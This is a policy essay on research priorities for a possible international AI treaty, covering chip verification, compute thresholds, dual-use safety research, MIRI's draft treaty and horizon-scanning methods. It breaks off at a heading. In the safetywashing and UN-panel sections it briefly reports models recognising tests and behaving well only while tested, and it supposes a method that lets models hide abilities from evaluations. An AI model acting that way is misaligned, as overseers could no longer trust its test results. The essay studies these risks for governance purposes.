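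The Singapore reports set priorities without ranking them numerically. The 2026 edition suggests that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, and it picks out the most urgent directions in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control. But it does not indicate whether a funder with money for one project should choose a better cyber test or a better way to oversee AI research. The contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise. Seeking consensus probably makes ranking harder, because a participant can more easily accept a colleague's topic as one of many than as more important than her own. The reports are therefore a good source of candidates, but a treaty body would still have to score the candidates separately.

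Both editions also exclude policy research. The exclusion reflects the scope of the exercise, not a judgement about importance, since both editions state that technical solutions are insufficient by themselves. The omission would matter a great deal to a treaty body, which would want to know which reporting rules companies obey and which penalties deter them. The United Nations panel's list partly covers it by including the effectiveness of governance.

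The Singapore reports use "verification" mainly to mean checking that software meets its specification. A diplomat who looked under that heading for ways to check another state's compliance would find little, because most of that material is under the headings of control and resilience.

### Image-based abuse as a test case

Image-based abuse shows why the kind of gap matters. It includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The harm is large and growing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who reported within a year that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes. A body that ranked topics by number of victims might conclude that it should fund much more research on this abuse.

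The contributors, by contrast, call the science in this area "comparatively mature" and see the main obstacles in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Developers can already filter abusive material out of training data, run classifiers that detect it, and mark generated images with watermarks or labels. These tools are imperfect, since altering an image may remove its watermark. The contributors compare them to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though criminals can evade it. Shared filters look especially easy to adopt because no developer benefits from having such material in its data. Some commercial providers still lack effective safeguards.

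For these providers, a common standard and a penalty for ignoring it would probably achieve more than another paper on better filters. Why they do not use what already exists is an open research question, and it belongs largely to the policy research that the Singapore process leaves out.

However, "mature" describes only part of the problem. Most models that reputable developers run on their own servers refuse requests for such images, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and then remove its safeguards or retrain it. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" an ability permanently, but the best methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, so the field still lacks a method that works. It also lacks evidence, and the contributors want better measurements of how often the abuse happens and how it affects children.

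A treaty body concerned with continuity would not put image-based abuse near the top of its list, since such abuse does not threaten organised society. It might still fund the work on open-weight models, because the contributors also recommend durable unlearning for biological and chemical weapons, where keeping dangerous knowledge out of a downloadable model could help prevent a pandemic.

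## Research that a treaty would depend on or restrict

A treaty would create research gaps of its own. To enforce a limit on AI training, states would need ways to detect violations and a measurable threshold at which the limit applies. To lift the limit, they would need to know what evidence would show that doing so was safe. A treaty might also forbid some research, possibly including work that makes AI safer.

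### Checking that states comply

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules. They would also have to check that the state has no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to rule out hidden data centres. One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away, as long as nobody has copied its secret key to another machine. Location signals are one option in the Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested,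 and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and a published trial would be much better evidence than either statement.

The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The chip bill would also do only part of what a treaty needs, because it applies only to chips that go abroad, and China would want to know about the chips inside the United States as well.

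Physical inspections need less new technology, but their timing matters. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and that a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each state. The state must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Researchers could run mock inspections to find out whether a smuggler could still move the evidence in that time.

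Inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. A state might claim that a data centre only runs finished models for users (inference) while secretly training a new model there. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on their own machines and compare the results. Tiny rounding differences between runs seemed to rule out an exact match, so a cheating state could blame any discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference results do match exactly if the inspector knows a few facts, such as the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the system processed together. This helps with inference but not yet with training. Baker and colleagues also list the detection of code and data designed to defeat partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

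Reruns can't reveal work that a state never declared, so inspectors might measure electricity as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose operators were not trying to hide anything. Even in those conditions, 95% may be too low. If 10 of 10,000 computing jobs broke the rules and the software misclassified 5% of both violations and permitted jobs, it would catch nine or ten violations and raise about 500 false alarms. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training from power use, and no systematic test against deliberate evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to address evasion with measurements of the electrical current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip, some of them taken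 while training ran hidden inside declared inference, but a treaty would have to cover data centres with thousands of chips.

States will also want to protect their secrets, since a data centre may hold military data or a model worth billions of dollars. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable that leaves the building. The taps would record only a "hash" of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which matters because each side would suspect a chip the other had made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of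 engineers for a few months, which would make it a cheap early project for a treaty body.

A more ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. The difficulty is that these proofs require a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) breaks down the computation needed for inference, for fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and for small-scale training. All three are far smaller tasks than training a frontier model, and the survey lists seven open problems that hinder practical use.

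Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, so a project that started today would finish in five and a half to eight years. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, and a treaty would then have to win over more manufacturers. This is a strong reason to start the research before states agree on a treaty.

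Negotiators would not have to wait for all of this research. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues also point to national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that involves only a few loyal accomplices. Better technology may mainly help by reducing the intrusion that states would have to accept.

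### Where duties begin

Treaty duties have to begin at a threshold that everyone can measure. Most rules and proposals base it on training compute. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari doubts three assumptions behind this threshold: that regulators can get reliable compute figures, that it separates dangerous systems from the rest, and that it will stay useful. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

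A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be 1/64 of the largest run in three years, and many ordinary models would exceed it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP for similar reasons. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall, which would let more actors violate an agreement. That would be a reason to lower the threshold.

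Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. They might train a small model on the outputs of a large one, split a training run between places that report separately, or keep improving an existing model. MIRI's draft sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on all further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

A treaty could instead base duties on what a system can do. The draft partly does this by letting its agency pause a reported training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but it does not define "worrisome". The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for practical thresholds of unacceptable risk in biology and chemistry, and for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a model scores below a set level on a risk test, states would still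 need separate evidence that the level keeps them safe.

This evidence would have to exist before a crisis, because nobody could commission and finish a study in the time the draft allows for emergency decisions. The agency's Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council has 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes.

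### When to lift a restriction

Research on lifting restrictions seems to be at an earlier stage than research on verification. Miotti leaves the condition for lifting a compute cap undefined, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains why it is hard to define. Everyone should be able to tell whether a condition has been met, but the clearest conditions tend to be poor measures of safety, because progress in research and in society's resilience is hard to judge unambiguously.

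A calendar date for relaxing a limit is clear but doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. "Researchers can reliably align superhuman systems" describes what states care about, but they could argue for years about whether it had been achieved. A compromise might use a test agreed in advance. One team could plant hidden flaws in 100 models, and states would relax the limit if independent teams found the flaws in at least 95 of them. This would be easy to check, but planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training. Researchers would have to measure that difference before anyone relied on the test.

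The conditions for relaxing a restriction also affect whether states stay in the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that governments will probably change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. If the conditions look impossible to meet, a state has more reason to cheat or leave. The paper also predicts little overlap between the tools for verifying restrictions and those for verifying that a relaxation condition holds. A treaty body that spent its whole budget on chip monitoring might therefore be able to enforce a limit without having good grounds to lift it.

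### Research that helps both sides

Dual-use research can reduce risk but can also make AI systems more capable or more dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate highly. This improves both the model's behavior and its performance. Safety work can also raise risk indirectly, by allowing a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

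The usual guide for such cases is differential technology development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It recommends speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The order in which they arrive matters even if nobody can stop either kind for good. Suppose a project would bring a reliable method of control forward by a year and a dangerous capability forward by three months. The world would gain nine months of preparation, so the project would be worth funding. If the numbers were reversed, the project would do harm, even though the researchers could truthfully call it safety research. The principle is hard to apply because nobody can estimate these times well.

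A 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, *Safetywashing*, offered a partial check by measuring how closely safety benchmarks, or standard tests, correlated with general capability. It estimated general capability by combining each language model's scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. Several benchmarks for ethics and truthfulness correlated closely with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by building a more capable model. Others did not, and on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe. The study defined "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety progress, and recommended that benchmark designers report how closely their benchmarks correlate with capability.

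A high correlation suggests that companies will probably improve truthfulness anyway while building better products, so public money may achieve more elsewhere, even though truthfulness is important. The check has become harder to apply since 2024 because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, now often recognise tests. If a more capable model is better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, its safety score can rise without any change in how it behaves in real use.

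### What the draft treaty would forbid

MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it goes much further than steering funds. It would restrict five kinds of research:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they improve capability or efficiency
- training spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware
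- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division would classify each activity as "controlled", meaning states must monitor it, or "banned". Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. States would have to penalise violations. The agency could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

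The case for these rules is that better algorithms keep weakening a compute limit, so a treaty that ignored research would have to keep lowering the limit. The draft also suggests that few people might need to be watched. It quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. But the rules would cover everyone who had worked on a restricted topic, a far larger group.

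The rules could block safety work. Human feedback training would probably fall under the first category, because it improves performance. The ban on other approaches to AI could stop someone from developing a design that is easier to understand and control than today's models. Alignment researchers work close to restricted topics, so some might choose another career rather than have an agency follow their movements.

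The draft partly addresses this. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, so most testing would remain unrestricted. The Executive Council could also exempt safety evaluations from the compute limits, but that takes a two-thirds majority, so six of the 15 members could block it. The article on restricted research has no similar exemption for safety. Researchers could only ask the Research Controls division to clarify or move the boundary. A real treaty should probably include a fast route for approving safety projects, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The route would need strict review, since every developer would have a reason to describe its work as safety research.

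Research on verification can be dual-use as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on its subject could guide people trying to evade the restrictions, and that others could use the tools for harm. Technology that finds hidden AI training could also help a government monitor its citizens' computers.

### Where rivals could work together

If rival states fund research jointly, each also has to consider what the other might gain. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks, and the table combines the first two.

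| Area | Gains in capability | Exposure of secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Inspectors may learn about chips and site security | A partner could hide a "backdoor" that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Minimal, since they record existing knowledge | Avoidable by choice of topic | States may steer standards to their own advantage |
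| Infrastructure | Tools and computing power can serve other research | Depends on links to national systems | Misuse or sabotage of shared resources |
| Evaluations | Methods that draw out a model's full ability may help a rival | High for tests of cyber and weapons skills | Joint tests may give access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They base this on reasoning and past examples, and do not measure the risks. The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent by working together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Joint development makes it more likely that both sides will trust the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find faults, to make backdoors harder to hide.

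The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites this work but is more optimistic, stating that parties can agree on research priorities and share much of what researchers learn with little or no competitive disadvantage. That applies much better to an incident-reporting standard than to a test of whether a model can design a pathogen. In the talks between the United States and China on testing advanced models, officials could likewise agree on how to document a test without revealing much, but comparing their best methods for drawing out cyber skills would show each side how to get more from its own models.

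### A hard case: predicting new capabilities

Forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow ranked first in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, although only three or four experts rated it. To make these forecasts, researchers fit a curve to the task scores of models trained with increasing amounts of compute, then extend the curve to larger models. Some abilities barely show in small models and then appear quite suddenly, which makes them hard to forecast. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that results from small models can still give early signs of new behaviour in large ones.

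A treaty body would have an unusually strong reason to fund this work. If the curve suggested that models begin to give real help with designing a pathogen at around 10^26 FLOP, states could set their limit at 10^25 without anyone having built the dangerous model. If a treaty already banned large training runs, extrapolating from smaller ones would be among the few ways to learn whether the ban was too strict or too loose.

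One respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits. A company that saw the same curve would learn roughly how much computing power to buy. If the researchers had also compared training methods, the company would learn which was cheapest. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests for dangerous abilities, since anyone trying to build such an ability could use the tests to measure progress.

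The respondent suggested supporting independent researchers and academic laboratories and letting them work with the most advanced models. This would stop companies from keeping the best forecasts to themselves, but the results would still spread because academics usually publish.

Narrower grants would deal with more of the problem. A treaty body could fund forecasts that use already public training methods and cover a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It could exclude comparisons of training methods, which would help developers most. Reviewers could check the results before publication and withhold details that would mainly help someone build the capability. But a state will not limit its industry on the basis of data it has never seen, so experts from every member state would need access to the full data, including experts from the states most likely to misuse it.

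## How horizon scanning finds problems early

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that few people recognise yet but that may matter later. It comes before forecasting, because researchers can forecast a dangerous capability only after someone has thought of it. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as covering both threats and opportunities over the medium and long term.

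Suppose a small laboratory publishes a design for an AI chip that computes with light and uses far less electricity. A horizon scanner notices the paper and asks whether a treaty body should know about it. A forecaster estimates the chance that such chips will have a tenth of the market by 2032. A scenario planner assumes that they will and works out how inspectors could find hidden data centres that draw little power. Incident monitoring starts only after an event such as the discovery of an undeclared data centre full of these chips.

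*Trouble on the horizon* finds that many invasive-species studies described as horizon scans do not qualify, because they only gather near-term information about known kinds of risk. It also excludes surveys of hot topics, because they catalogue ideas that people already have. By this standard, the Singapore Consensus is not a horizon scan, since its contributors list priorities they already broadly agree on.

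*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* contrasts evidence synthesis, which combines the findings of many studies on a topic, with the search for "weak signals", or early hints that a development may become important. A weak signal may be a single paper or patent, which leaves little to synthesise.

### One scan from start to finish

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at the University of Cambridge, began a long-running series of horizon scans after new biofuel policies took conservationists by surprise. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) says they might have foreseen the issue if they had been looking.

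Sutherland and his colleagues ran the first global scan in 2009 and have repeated it every year. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth. Its 26 participants included scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues, drawn from their own research or from consulting others. Together they consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers dropped six about recent shifts in funding and merged duplicates, which left 88.

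Every participant then scored all 88 issues alone and in confidence. They gave each issue a score from 1 to 1,000 based on how novel it was and how much it might affect biodiversity in the next 5–10 years. Scoring so many issues is tiring, so the organisers used three differently ordered lists to stop the same issues from always coming last. They also converted each person's scores into ranks, so a generous scorer had no more influence than a harsh one.

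The first cut reduced the list to 35 issues. The organisers replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. They also judged three issues too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue, and one issue stayed on the list this way.

Each participant then investigated four or five issues that someone else had submitted, so three or four people checked each issue. The group met in September 2025, with 23 people in person and three online. They discussed each issue in turn and then scored it again. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list. Using the median limits the influence of a single enthusiastic participant. If four people rank an issue 40th and its proposer ranks it first, the mean rank is about 32, but the median is 40.

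Several of the 15 issues came from well outside conservation. Some military drones in Ukraine trail fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming, and the abandoned cable may total 2,900 km for every kilometre of front line, enough to kill birds and livestock. Appetite-suppressing drugs could reduce demand for beef and therefore for pasture. A panel that read only conservation journals would probably have missed both issues.

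The list also included low-power optical AI chips. Conservationists are interested in them because data centres might need less energy and water with them. A treaty body would be concerned that inspectors who recognise AI training by its power use might have to recalibrate or replace their methods.

Horizon scanning is cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon reported an annual budget of £9,000 and said they often spent less, though this figure presumably excludes the participants' time.

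### What became of the first issues

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 issues from 2009 through the scientific literature and the news. Five had become widely known and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had minor effects, and three had not emerged. The success rate is one in three if only widespread effects count, and 11 in 15 if moderate effects count too. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before they caught the public's attention.

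These figures cannot show what the scan missed, because the reviewers started from the scan's own list. Counting the misses would require listing the developments that mattered most to conservation in the 2010s and checking how many the 2009 panel had chosen. The success rate also lacks a comparison group. If the candidates the panel rejected grew in importance just as often, the scoring added nothing.

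A treaty body could test this at little cost by keeping a list of the candidates it rejects. The 2026 scan rejected about 70. Ten years later, outsiders could judge the chosen and rejected issues without knowing which were which. This would also avoid a weakness of the 2019 review, in which organisers of the scan assessed their own work.

The review also looked at 12 conservation organisations. The share working on an issue rose for nine of the 15 issues and fell for six, so being listed did not guarantee lasting attention. More encouragingly, the reviewers found little evidence that participants' expertise determined which topics they identified.

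Vague issues are easy to count as successes. In 2016 the panel listed "artificial superintelligence". A decade later, Sutherland and colleagues describe its development as rapid, but their examples are software that helps conservationists identify species and process images and sound recordings. This software is far less capable than the superintelligence that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. When panels choose an issue, they should write down what would count as its arrival.

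A warning can be useful even if the predicted problem never occurs, because the warning may help prevent it. The 2016 panel also warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. In 2021, an agreement took effect that prevents such fishing for at least 16 years, with signatories including the United States, Russia and China. The scan may have helped, but Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected its outcome.

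Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) concludes that horizon scanning should improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That aim seems sensible, but it needs its own test. A treaty body could test preparedness by recording what anyone did about each issue within a year, such as starting a study or changing an inspection manual.

### Scans of biological risk

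Kemp and colleagues applied the method to bioengineering, which could help cure diseases or make weapons. Their 38 participants started with 83 issues, discussed 41 at a workshop and chose 20, including the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain. The organisers did not rank the final 20, because small differences in score would have suggested more precision than the method has.

They also did more to encourage disagreement. At least two "cynics" researched each issue before the workshop. Whoever had proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. Two participants secretly acted as devil's advocates by proposing speculative issues, and two others did so at the workshop by arguing against the prevailing view.

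The first pair of devil's advocates proposed nine issues, and four reached the final list of 20. Kemp and colleagues point out that a pair of participants would normally contribute only about one. But these two had submitted more issues than most people, and about two of any nine candidates would be expected to reach the list by chance. The result is promising, but luck could explain it.

The ranking changed a great deal after discussion. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. It also suggests that the first scores were a poor guide, since randomly shuffling the 41 shortlisted issues would have brought about ten new ones into the top 20. Part of the change may be due to attendance, as only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop.

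An issue just below the first cut may be as good as one just above it. A treaty body should discuss as many candidates as it has time for, and let participants bring back a few that scored low. It should not assume that the second ranking is more accurate than the first, because nobody has yet checked both against what happened later.

Timing is harder to get right than the choice of issues. Kemp and colleagues summarise an earlier scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017). Its participants expected human genome editing to become relevant within five years, and it did when the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. They also listed "platform technologies" against new pandemics, which vaccine developers can adapt from one virus to another, but thought they were more than ten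 years away. Within three years, developers were adapting such platforms to COVID-19.

Research funders need questions rather than the issues that a horizon scan produces. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) used a related procedure to collect questions directly. Its 41 participants consulted another 168 experts and gathered 450 questions. In a first vote, 32 participants picked the best tenth of the questions in each field they knew. At a workshop, 35 participants then sorted the questions into gold, silver and bronze, and rated 80 as gold.

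Each question had to be answerable by a realistic study, and the answer could not depend on value judgements. A treaty body could use the same rule, which would allow "How often do inspectors miss a hidden training run?" but exclude "How much risk is acceptable?" But the rule is hard to keep. One of the final 80 questions was which principles the UK should adopt for newly created species, and no study can settle that without value judgements.

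| | Conservation scan for 2026 | Bioengineering scan, 2020 | UK biological security questions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 38 | 41 |
| Candidates | 88 issues | 83 issues | 450 questions |
| Final list | 15 | 20 | 80 |
| Share kept | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| Time from workshop to publication | About 3 months | Almost 8 months | Almost 18 months |

### Loud topics and slow cycles

A scan can fill up with topics that are already widely discussed. In the bioengineering scan, an average of 69% of participants had heard of each issue on the final list, only slightly below the 71% for the shortlist. Under the 2026 conservation scan's rule, an issue that familiar would have been too well known. One likely cause is that the bioengineering scan used a single score for novelty, plausibility and impact, so high impact could make up for low novelty.

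Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the criteria separately but thought it would be too much work for too little benefit. With 88 issues and three criteria, each participant would have had to give 264 scores. A treaty body could instead first ask participants which issues they already know, set the familiar ones aside, and have participants score only the rest for importance.

The treaty body would still need another way to cover familiar issues. Sutherland and colleagues thought cuts to science funding could do serious damage, but left them out because they were already happening. In AI safety, a strict novelty rule would exclude most of the unsolved problems in the Singapore Consensus. A horizon scan can therefore add to a list of known gaps but cannot replace it.

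AI tools could make the crowding worse. A language model learns from what people have already written, so it may be more likely to suggest a popular topic than an overlooked one. Participants in the 2026 conservation scan used generative AI to prepare two issues. The organisers discovered this during preparations and gave both issues extra scrutiny, and neither reached the top 15.

The choice of participants also limits what a scan can find. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people who understood the wide range of new technologies well. Most of the bioengineering participants came from developed economies, and those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia did not make it to the workshop. Secrecy is a further problem for AI, because the first people to see a new capability often work for a company that does not let them talk about it. A treaty could help by protecting employees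 who submit issues in confidence.

An annual scan is also slow for frontier AI. At the recent growth rate, the largest training runs would use four times as much compute by the next scan. Publication adds to the delay. The workshop for the UK biological security questions took place in July 2019, and by the time the list appeared in January 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 40,000 people in the UK. Kemp and colleagues note that some of the questions could help with the pandemic, but those questions would have been more useful to researchers a year earlier.

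A treaty body could keep the full exercise annual but accept new issues all year. A small standing group could check submissions every month and circulate urgent ones immediately. Some warnings would be false alarms, so the group should state how strong the evidence is for each one and withdraw any that prove wrong.

Horizon scanning helps only if someone acts on the results. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* describes horizon scanning in the British government as fairly fragmented, with departments working in isolation and struggling to combine their efforts. It also argues that relying heavily on robust evidence makes it harder to find "unknown unknowns". The Antarctic research community has had better results. According to Kemp and colleagues, its scan influenced funding and policy and helped researchers draw up a roadmap for the work.

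### How the task disappeared from the UN panel's mandate

In early 2025 the United Nations seemed likely to assign horizon scanning to its new scientific panel on AI. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, drew together ideas from consultations with member states. Under its proposed mandate, the panel would "conduct horizon scanning to assess the future directions" of AI, offer early warnings about fast-changing technologies, and start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity.

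The paper did not claim to propose final wording. Negotiators then worked through a first draft in March and four revisions between May and July, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August as resolution 79/325, leaves out the task and does not mention "horizon scanning" or "early warning". It also leaves out the proposal that the panel start its own research.

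| | Elements paper, February 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Assessments of AI's capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks | Assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research |
| Looking ahead | Horizon scanning and early warnings | No such task |
| New research | Targeted research on capacity gaps | No such task |
| Regular output | Assessments at least once a year | One summary report a year |
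| Extra output | Specialised briefs | Thematic briefs, and updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year |

The new wording matters because the panel's mandate is now to synthesise evidence. Suppose a laboratory reports in October that a new training method lets models hide their abilities from tests. The panel would have little to synthesise until other researchers had studied the method, and its next annual report might still be months away. The twice-yearly updates would not fill the gap, because they exist for the panel's co-chairs to hear member states' views.

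States may have had political reasons for the change. A summary of published research rarely embarrasses a government, but an early warning might concern a technology that only one country's companies possess. The new intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, however, does have horizon scanning among its tasks.

The AI panel still has some room to look ahead. It can set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and write thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. It could use one brief each year to collect findings that have so far appeared in only one or two papers. The resolution provides for a secretariat only within existing UN resources, but a scan on the conservation model costs so little that money should not be a serious obstacle. However, no one would have to respond to the panel's warnings.

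The elements paper did not say who should respond either. A treaty could name the organ that receives a warning and give it a deadline to reply, even if the reply is only that it needs more evidence. States will have a chance to restore the task to the UN panel when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, at the session that opens in September 2027.

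## How expert judgement is collected and combined

A treaty body with a list of possible problems has to judge how likely and how serious each one is. It will find no usable data for most of them. For example, there are no records of how often inspectors miss a hidden training run, because no such inspections have taken place. The body would have to ask experts, and expert elicitation is a structured way of doing that. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a methods guide for health economists, recommends elicitation where data are too sparse to estimate a quantity and its uncertainty, and advises asking more than one expert.

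According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, the best practice is to ask a diverse group whose members can share information and question each other's reasoning. The group can then talk until it agrees on one answer, or the organisers can calculate one from the members' separate answers. Talking spreads knowledge, but a senior or confident member may sway the rest. A calculation prevents that, but it also averages in the answers of people who misread the question.

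### Delphi

The Delphi method is designed to let experts share knowledge without anyone dominating. Each expert answers the questions privately and usually gives reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert may then revise their answers. After one or more further rounds, the organisers calculate a group result, often a mean or a median.

Suppose ten experts estimate how long it would take to develop a meter that counts operations inside an AI chip. Eight answer two to four years, and two answer eight years. The panel reads the comments and finds that the two were counting the time until enough chips had the meter, while the others meant a working prototype. The organisers reword the question, and most of the disagreement disappears. If the two had instead given longer estimates because they knew about a manufacturing problem, the others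 might have raised theirs.

Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but experts can still feel pressure to agree with the majority. An expert who sees that her answer is far from the median may move towards it because she has learned something, or only because she dislikes disagreeing with the group. The final numbers look the same in both cases. A treaty body should therefore ask people who change their answers to explain why, and not treat a narrower spread as proof of accuracy.

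### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer variant of Delphi that adds open discussion but keeps the scores private. The bioengineering horizon scan used it.

In the "investigate" step, experts learn what the questions mean, look at the evidence and make a first estimate alone. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers the effect of land use on African plants and animals, shows how much preparation this can take. The organisers held a one-hour online meeting for each broad group of species, and often changed their groupings in response to the experts' comments. Experts then received written instructions and a spreadsheet, and could leave out species or land uses they did not know well.

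The experts then discuss the anonymous first estimates. They compare evidence and clear up ambiguous terms, but they do not have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. For a quantity, organisers commonly ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from fixing on one number and adding a token margin of error.

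The evidence for IDEA is encouraging, though much of it comes from people who helped to develop it. Kemp and colleagues cite research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by some of the protocol's developers, reports that IDEA has helped groups predict which published findings other researchers could replicate. Its use is also spreading, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, November 2026) introduced it to researchers who run trials for rare diseases.

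### Cooke's classical model

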